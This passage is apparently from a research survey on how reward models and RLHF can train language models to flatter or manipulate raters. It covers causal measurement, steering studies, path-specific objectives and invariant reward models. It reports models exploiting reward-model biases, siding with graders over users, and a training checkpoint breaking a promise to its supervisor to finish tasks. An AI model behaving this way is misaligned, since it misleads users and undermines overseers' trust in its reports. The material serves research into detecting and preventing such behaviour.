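Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model of the second kind. They trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, although it had learned about those only from the documents.

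Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, turned this idea into a measurement for other models. They make two copies of a model and train each on synthetic documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature of a response and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of responses with the feature, the measure is

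```
gap = log-odds of R (grader wants the feature, users don't)
      − log-odds of R (users want the feature, grader doesn't)
```

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues put the information into training documents instead of the prompt because models sometimes recognise a preference in the prompt as a test.

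The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to serve a different party: the grader, users, or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to serve users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training, and point out that the model they started from already favoured the grader.

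They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The features were neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

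A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
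| Late | 87% | 9% |

Another possible explanation for the widening gap is that later checkpoints absorb the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several others and concluded that none adequately accounted for the results.

These experiments change what the model has learned about its grader, which is a possible cause of manipulation. They are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it has learned. But the documents described an automatic grader for code, so the size of the effect for human raters is unknown. A positive gap also doesn't show that a pathway is manipulative, because graders reward clear explanations too.

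### Tracing the score inside a reward model

A reward model's output is itself a prediction of approval, so researchers can follow a feature of a response all the way to predicted approval within one network. The last step is often simple. The model multiplies its final activations h by a fixed list of weights w and adds a constant:

```
reward = w · h + b
```

Because h is a sum of what each component adds, the reward also splits exactly into one contribution per component. But these contributions were a poor guide to causal effects in two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared them with the effects of swapping each component's activations between a preferred and a rejected response. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. In one comparison in Skywork, a component in the last layer made the largest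 contribution, but swapping its activations had almost no effect. Swapping those of a component in the first layer had the largest effect.

Nadaf's explanation is that other paths can make up for the loss of a late component, but later components can't recover what an early one fails to supply. The comparison used only one pair of responses for each of three kinds of quality, so the exact correlations mean little. Still, it clearly shows that measuring a component's contribution to the score can't replace intervening on that component.

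Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to break the score into features that people can interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds this step into the reward model itself. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) looks for features that mark reward hacking, meaning high scores for faulty reasoning, and adjusts the score to remove their influence. Both methods could show which features raise a reward model's score, but human approval may depend on different features.

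### Sending the altered responses back to raters

An evaluator can weaken a flattery direction to see how the model's text depends on it, but has to show people the altered responses to learn how much their approval depends on the direction.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to doing this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a steering direction for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. They applied it to Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths, from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

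| Rating | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding versions (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 (5.4 to 9.5) |
| Likeable | +5.4 (3.4 to 7.5) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) |

The direction made people like the model more but not find it more helpful, so whether an evaluator records an approval gain depends on which of the two they ask about. The advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of single conversations, which developers typically use for training, therefore overstate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run.

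Appeal peaked at moderate steering strength and fell at higher strengths. Kirk and colleagues also placed 100 existing models on the same scale by scoring their responses, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28. A similar scale for flattery could show how much an old and a new model differ in how they flatter users.

Their ratings compare versions of one model, and the main results don't include the accuracy of its answers. A study of an approval gain would need both models and an answer key. It could proceed as follows:

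1. Take a model before and after an update, so that their components are comparable, and choose prompts with settled answers. Include some where the user makes a mistake and some where the user deserves praise.
2. Collect pairs of responses that differ only in unearned praise, and use them to find a flattery direction. Confirm on new prompts that it tracks flattery in both versions.
3. Measure how far each model's activations lie along this direction on each prompt.
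4. Generate the new model's responses again with its position on the direction set to the old model's. Also generate a control set by making a change of the same size in a random direction.
5. Mark every response against the answer key, and have people who don't know its source count the unearned compliments.
6. Show each rater one randomly chosen version of a prompt's response: the old model's, the new model's, the altered one or the control.

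Step 4 restores the old model's level of flattery and keeps the new model's other behaviour, so the resulting change in approval is a natural indirect effect.

Suppose 60% of raters approve the old model's responses, 72% the new model's, 67% the altered ones and 72% the control. Restoring the old level of flattery removes 5 points of the 12-point gain, or 42%. Approval doesn't fall in the control, so merely disturbing the activations probably doesn't explain the drop.

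Checking the answers against the answer key may change this figure. Suppose the alteration leaves correctness unchanged on 95% of prompts, where approval falls by 4 points, and turns a right answer into a wrong one on the other 5%, where approval falls by 24 points. The first group contributes 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points to the loss and the second 0.05 × 24 = 1.2. Only the 3.8 points, or 32% of the gain, can be attributed to flattery with correctness held constant. The other 1.2 points mix lost flattery with lost accuracy.

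The measured drop in approval can also understate the effect of flattery. If the direction includes sycophantic agreement, weakening it will make some answers more accurate. The approval gained from that accuracy would offset part of the approval lost by reducing flattery.

Directions and features can represent more than their labels describe. When Nadaf added a "confidence" direction to Skywork's activations, the reward rose by about 0.77 for each unit added. A "hedging" direction, which should have roughly the opposite effect, raised it by 0.71. Perhaps both directions also represented some general property of good responses. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, found a feature that was active when their copy of Marks and colleagues' model exploited reward-model biases. In the original model, the same feature was active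 mainly on technical and scientific text. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering with sycophancy features also made a model more likely to notice that it was being tested.

If a flattery direction also encoded clarity, the altered responses would be harder to follow, and the evaluator would blame the whole loss of approval on missing flattery. An answer key can't detect this, because a muddled answer may still be correct. Steering can cause a similar error if it pushes activations outside their normal range and makes the text incoherent. Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate the steered model's responses beforehand and found no significant trend in coherence as the strength changed. Nadaf's software includes a check that flags activations unlike those the model normally produces. The random control in step 4 also helps. *LLMs Know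 They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses a comparable control, choosing random attention heads whose output weights match the size of those under study.

Other components may also compensate for the change. If either of two components is enough to produce a compliment, disabling only one leaves the response as flattering as before. Each then seems to have no effect, although disabling both would remove the compliment. This doesn't always happen. Among the attention heads that Vig and colleagues studied, the separate effects added up to within about 11% of the joint effect. Raters see only the text, so the count of compliments in step 5 would show whether the alteration had worked. It wouldn't show whether the model had started to sound more confident as it flattered less, so the people who count compliments should also rate confidence.

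The best check is probably to compare steering with direct editing, where an editor deletes only the unearned praise and raters judge the edited versions too. If editing lowers approval by 3 points and steering lowers it by 5, the direction probably encodes something besides praise. If the two methods give similar results, the evaluator can then use steering in live conversations, where editing isn't practical.

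## Training a model on the legitimate pathway only

A developer who has decided which pathways are legitimate could try to train a model that earns reward only through them. Some methods change the training objective so that the model isn't rewarded for effects that pass through a protected variable, such as a user's beliefs. Others keep the usual objective but change the reward model so that its scores don't depend on unwanted attributes such as length or flattery.

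### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies path-specific effects to training. For example, a recommendation system might win more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. A reward for users having the right tastes would be hard to write, so Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the system's incentive to influence tastes.

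They call a variable "delicate" if it has two properties:

- **Subtle:** it is hard to specify a reward for, perhaps because people disagree about which values are better or because the law forbids rewarding any of them.
- **Manipulable:** deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm.

Removing the incentive to manipulate makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to cause harm. A puzzle box, for example, is both manipulable and stable, because pressing the right spots opens it but random fumbling won't.

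The objective scores each action as if it could not change the delicate state:

```
ordinary score of action a       = E[ U( a, π, Z(a) ) ]
path-specific score of action a  = E[ U( a, π, Z(ā) ) ]
```

Here U is the total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards, and Z is the course of the delicate state over time. The ordinary score uses the course Z would take after action a, while the path-specific score uses the course it would have taken after a default action ā. Subtracting the total reward of the default action from the path-specific score gives the path-specific effect that bypasses the delicate state. The amount subtracted is the same for every candidate action, so it doesn't affect which one scores best.

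The designer can choose the default course in three ways:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate how the delicate state would evolve under a policy that the designer trusts. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice.
- **State baseline:** use a rule for how the state tends to evolve by itself.
- **Fixed state:** assume that the state stays as it is now, which is reasonable if it changes little.

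The default must not depend on the action under evaluation, because that would restore the incentive.

In a simple example of how the objective works, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
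| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Push the person | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific objective fixes the person's position at "on the path", so the short path still appears blocked after a push. Because pushing gains nothing under this objective, the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

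The agent can still respond to changes it didn't aim for. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each push. They consider this flexibility desirable in many settings. It is less desirable in a conversation, where a chatbot that accidentally misled a user could then exploit the mistake.

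They also tested the method on simulated recommendation systems. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked on articles became more loyal and visited more often. Periodically, copies of the most successful systems replaced the least successful ones, so selection favoured systems that made users more predictable. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but considered loyalty fair to pursue. They then scored each system as if preferences had stayed at their starting values or had followed one of the other default courses.

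All three defaults slowed preference drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing how loyalty developed. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. But preferences still drifted, even when recommendations were random, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate systems sped this up by showing users the same topics more often.

One limit of the method is that removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. A system optimised only to show interesting content would radicalise this user even with no incentive to do so. Showing that a state is stable enough to rule this out is an open problem.

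The other limit is that experiments generally can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, because the ordinary state after the first action is a recanting witness, meaning it affects approval through both the pathway the objective must keep and the one it must exclude. In a conversation, for example, the content of a chatbot's first reply can raise later approval legitimately by being useful, but also by changing what the user believes in later turns, which the objective must exclude. A designer can compute the effect in a simulator or under further assumptions. In other cases, the three defaults only approximate the effect, but they remove the incentive even when the approximation is poor.

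In their work on characterising manipulation, Carroll and colleagues describe the broader strategy as hiding an incentive. The system optimises using a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which its outputs can't affect some part of the user's state. They also note that a system with an incentive to influence people won't necessarily act on it, so hiding the incentive may change less than the theory suggests.

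### Protecting the rater's beliefs

A rater's beliefs seem to fit the definition of a delicate state, because it is hard to specify a reward for them and fabricated evidence can change them. A developer could therefore score each response by the approval it would get if the rater's beliefs followed a default course. However, this would also exclude the approval that honest explanations earn by changing beliefs.

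The earlier flu example shows the drawback. When 60% of raters think antibiotics cure flu, wrong advice gets 60% approval and correct advice gets 56%. The table keeps the same approval rates for each group of raters, but assumes that a good explanation corrects half of those who hold the misconception and a fabricated study misleads half of those who don't. Its columns compare ordinary approval with approval under two default courses for raters' beliefs.

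| Response | Ordinary approval | Belief fixed at what raters already think | Belief fixed at what a trusted answer would teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, no evidence | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Wrong advice, fabricated study | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Right advice, no explanation | 56% | 56% | 68% |
| Right advice, good explanation | 68% | 56% | 68% |

Holding beliefs at their starting point removes the 10 points gained from the fabricated study, but also the 12 points gained from the explanation. Wrong advice then scores higher than right advice, whatever evidence comes with either.

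Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the general problem "reward lock-in". In their model, a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, changes over time and determines how the person evaluates an AI system. One example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, approves of while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Training on those initial judgements would lead the chatbot to encourage these patterns, even if Charlie would later have questioned them.

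Letting the evaluation follow the person's changing state has the opposite problem. In another example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer, and each theory after that scores +100. A system that adds up his reactions over more than two steps will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such cases. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only optimal behaviour. They also found that changing an example's story while keeping its mathematics the same could make the influence seem welcome, which is further reason to think that a formal model can't determine whether influence is manipulative.

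Holding raters' beliefs fixed at what a trusted answer would teach them avoids lock-in, and in the last column of the table right advice scores 23 points higher. Showing raters the trusted answer before the response would approximate this, although a persuasive response might still change their minds. Explanations are still not rewarded, so this training would not encourage a model to explain. The developer also needs a trusted answer for every prompt, and could often use those answers to mark responses directly.

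In the table, the developer protects only beliefs about flu. Also protecting beliefs about how good the response is would make the result worse. With all of the rater's beliefs fixed, the model could earn approval only by pleasing the rater directly, so the objective would train the model to flatter.

A developer would need to protect beliefs from false or misleading evidence while leaving them open to good evidence. The developer would then have to judge the evidence, which is the same task that made it hard to write a reward for belief. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are hard to observe and that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

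### Where sycophancy enters

Changing the objective or the reward model can only affect sycophancy that arises in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weak preference for agreement in human ratings and also studied two later points where sycophancy can enter.

Sycophancy can enter through the rubric that a language model follows when it judges responses in place of human raters. The researchers had Claude Opus write rubrics for desirable values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause this problem. For each value, they trained a small Llama model on a rubric that emphasised it and on one that emphasised its opposite.

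After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to express these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite values. This 3-point gap was up from 0.3 points after 10 steps. The gap was positive for all 20 values, whereas for 20 randomly chosen values it was positive for some and negative for others. Training on a rubric can therefore make a model agree too much, though these results don't show how often this happens with developers' own rubrics.

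The other point comes after training, when an assistant receives information about its user. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often users encounter the problem.

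These results can't show which source matters most, because the researchers didn't train a model on the preference data and the training experiment used a single small model. But a reward model that ignores flattery in ordinary prompts may not prevent the increase caused by user profiles unless developers also include profiles in training.

### Deciding what a reward model should ignore

Several teams have tried to build reward models that respond to good qualities and ignore the attributes that merely accompany them. Their methods differ in who or what decides which attributes to ignore.

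Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, choose the attribute themselves. In their causal graph, an unwanted attribute Z, such as length, affects the text and also has a direct arrow to the human preference label, which represents bias in the raters. They want the reward to depend only on the parts of the text that Z doesn't affect. This property is called counterfactual invariance:

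```
r( T(z) ) = r( T(z′) )     for all values z and z′
```

T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if the attribute had taken the value z. The researchers rarely have the same response in two versions, so they enforce the weaker condition that rewards have the same distribution for every value of Z. For length, training adds a penalty that grows as the reward distributions for short and long responses become more different. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to the responses that raters preferred and those they rejected.

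To test the method on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They trained reward models on these pairs, then used the reward models to train language models. With an ordinary reward model, the sentence appeared in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. The basic method reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version reduced it to 19.8%.

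The drop is large, but the sentence "Yes, you are right" wasn't sycophantic. In the prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer and expresses doubt about it, so the sentence is true. The test therefore shows that the method can suppress a chosen phrase, not that it can distinguish flattery from deserved agreement. The researchers also say in a footnote that "true" in "true causality" refers to what the user believes is true, so a reward model that met this standard perfectly could still reward recommending antibiotics to someone who thinks they cure flu.

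Suppressing an attribute can also remove useful information. In a test on film reviews, the conditional method made predictions less dependent on whether a review mentioned music, acting or comedy, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned these topics fell from 72–76% to 56–61%. The basic method raised accuracy to 86–89%, though it reduced this dependence less.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, also decide for themselves what a model should ignore, but they train the language model directly instead of repairing a model of human approval. They distinguish evidence, such as a user's explanation of how a drug behaves in the body, from social pressure, such as "As a doctor, you should agree with me." Their definitions imply a causal graph of approval, though they don't draw one, in which evidence and pressure both affect the response but only evidence should.

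Their 800 training groups each contain a question, two sets of evidence that support opposite answers, and three levels of pressure. The reward has five parts:

- **Pressure resistance:** the response doesn't contradict what the model said without pressure.
- **Context fidelity:** the response follows from what the model said when it saw the same evidence without pressure.
- **Position consistency:** the response adopts the position that the evidence supports when the user is pushing for the opposite one.
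- **Agreement penalty:** the response loses reward for vague hedging or for endorsing the user's asserted opinion.
- **Factual correctness:** in mathematics and physics, the response matches an answer that can be checked.

Removing one part of the reward mainly worsened the behaviour that part was meant to control. For example, without the pressure term, the score for giving in to pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15, while the other scores changed little. These tests use the same kind of automatic text comparison as the reward, so results on a separate benchmark are more convincing. On that benchmark, training reduced the tendency to follow a user's wrong suggestion by about 16 or 17 points in all five models tested. But it did not reduce two other forms of sycophancy: accepting the user's framing of a situation and siding with the user in moral conflicts.

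The model's answer without pressure serves as the default course. Mohsin and colleagues call it an anchor, not a truth label, which lets them train on matters of opinion. But if that answer is wrong, resisting pressure means keeping the mistake. Pressure and evidence are also harder to tell apart than in the training data. For example, a doctor's opinion about a drug is some evidence even when the doctor gives no reasons.

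Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, leave the decision to a language model. In their graph, the true reward depends only on the question and on "causal" attributes of the answer, such as accuracy and relevance. Every other attribute is spurious, and nobody has to list them. The method, Crome, works in three steps:

1. A language model names the attributes that should determine quality for each question.
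2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the reward model learns to ignore their remaining differences.

Crome raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The best version of Crome also outperformed an earlier approach on 21 of 23 tests that changed the wording or format of a text without changing its meaning.

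The theoretical argument for Crome assumes that causal attributes don't affect spurious ones. This is doubtful for length, since a clearer explanation often takes more words. Srivastava and colleagues mention that length can change with clarity, and they use the tied pairs to deal with such cases. The language model might also name the wrong qualities, which is a harder problem. Crome still improved on earlier methods when a weaker model did the naming, but two models can share a bias. The rubrics that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied show how easily a language model can describe agreement as a form of support.

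In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use preference labels to sort the information in a response. Their graph divides it into causal factors, which should affect the reward, and non-causal factors, which shouldn't. Their system, CausalRM, compresses a response's internal representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor estimates human preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation until those estimates fail.

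CausalRM predicted human preferences in dialogue slightly better than a standard reward model (72.3% accuracy versus 70.6%). It was also much less sensitive to a misleading cue. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of most preferred responses in training, but to preferred and rejected responses equally often in testing. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. An earlier method that compresses the representation without dividing it lost 4.0 points, so compression may account for much of the improvement.

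This test is no closer to flattery than the one with "Yes, you are right", since the opening phrase neither praises the user nor agrees with a claim. Real flattery poses a problem for the method itself. CausalRM identifies causal factors by how well they predict human preferences, so flattery that reliably wins votes would count as one. The second predictor would push flattery into the causal factors, because it removes anything that predicts votes from the part that the reward ignores.

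Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use relevance to the prompt to separate the legitimate pathway from the manipulative one. They assume in their causal graph that unwanted attributes are independent of the prompt and the user's intent. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, and lower the reward when the reconstruction is poor. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. But refusing a dangerous request can look off-topic, so they switch the signal off when the preferred response seems much less relevant than the rejected one.

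The table compares how the five methods would probably treat unearned praise or agreement that raters reward.

| Method | Who or what decides | Likely treatment of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The researchers | Suppressed if they name it and can detect it, perhaps along with deserved agreement |
| Mohsin and colleagues | The researchers | Penalised when it endorses an opinion the user pushes, but general praise may remain |
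| Srivastava and colleagues | A language model | Ignored unless the model treats it as a good quality |
| Yang and colleagues | Human preference labels | Kept if it predicts votes |
| Lu and colleagues | Relevance to the prompt | Kept if it repeats or builds on the user's own claim |

### Does invariance remove a manipulative pathway?

These methods suggest a simple argument for how to make training legitimate:

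1. An attribute such as unearned praise raises human approval in a manipulative way.
2. An invariant reward model gives a response the same score with or without the attribute.
3. Training on this reward model therefore gives a language model no incentive to add the attribute.
4. The trained model therefore won't win approval through the manipulative pathway.

One difficulty is knowing whether a reward model is invariant. Wang and colleagues penalise statistical dependence between the reward and the attribute, and they acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that the gap can be as wide as possible. Suppose half of a set of prompts ask for feedback on essays and half ask for help with mathematics, and a reward model scores responses as follows:

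| | With praise | Without praise |
|---|---|---|
| Essay feedback | High | Low |
| Mathematics help | Low | High |

If praise is equally common for both kinds of prompt, half of the responses with praise and half of those without it score high. The reward is then independent of praise, so the penalty is zero, even though adding or removing praise would change the score of every response. A language model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so it would learn to flatter people who submit essays. Applying the penalty separately to each kind of prompt would fix this example, but the same pattern could occur within each kind.

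A good reward model can also fail the independence test. Suppose that step-by-step reasoning makes responses longer and more accurate, so that 70% of long responses are correct, compared with 40% of short ones. A reward model that gave 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones would average 0.7 on long responses and 0.4 on short ones. Padding an answer wouldn't change its score, so the reward is invariant to length, but the penalty would still push the model to reward correctness less. Fawkes and Evans show that invariance implies independence only after adjusting for causes that the attribute and the reward share, such as the step-by-step reasoning in this example.

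Even true invariance may be too strict. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant score can use only variables that the attribute doesn't affect. If the attribute affects every variable, the score has to be constant. Unearned agreement affects the conclusion of a response, so a reward model that was invariant to it would generally be unable to use the conclusion, and so couldn't reward a correct one.

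The argument also depends on each attribute belonging to a single pathway. In the earlier length example, extra information could account for 6 of the 7 points that longer responses gained. A reward model that ignored length and all its effects would not reward those 6 points. Similarly, ignoring whether a response contains citations removes the reward for finding real sources as well as the reward for inventing them.

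The last step fails if the model can raise approval through the same pathway with a different behaviour. A model that gets no reward for writing "Yes, you are right" may learn to call the user's idea perceptive. It may also flatter users as a side effect of another behaviour that the reward model still scores highly, as the recommendation systems changed users' tastes without an incentive to do so. Some manipulation also has no distinctive attribute to suppress, because an answer that matches a rater's false belief can look exactly like an ordinary answer.

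The argument works best for an attribute that has no legitimate use and that an editor can remove without changing anything else. Unearned praise nearly meets both conditions. A developer could test for invariance to it with the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues used. Passing that test is stronger evidence than independence across a dataset.

The developer would then have to test the trained models on people. Suppose ordinary training raises approval by 12 points, while training with the repaired reward model raises it by 9. The 3-point difference may be the effect of unearned praise, but the second model may also explain things less clearly or make more mistakes. Editing the unearned praise out of both models' responses would help to identify the cause. If the difference disappears, praise probably accounts for it. If it remains, the repaired reward model has changed something else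 that raters value.
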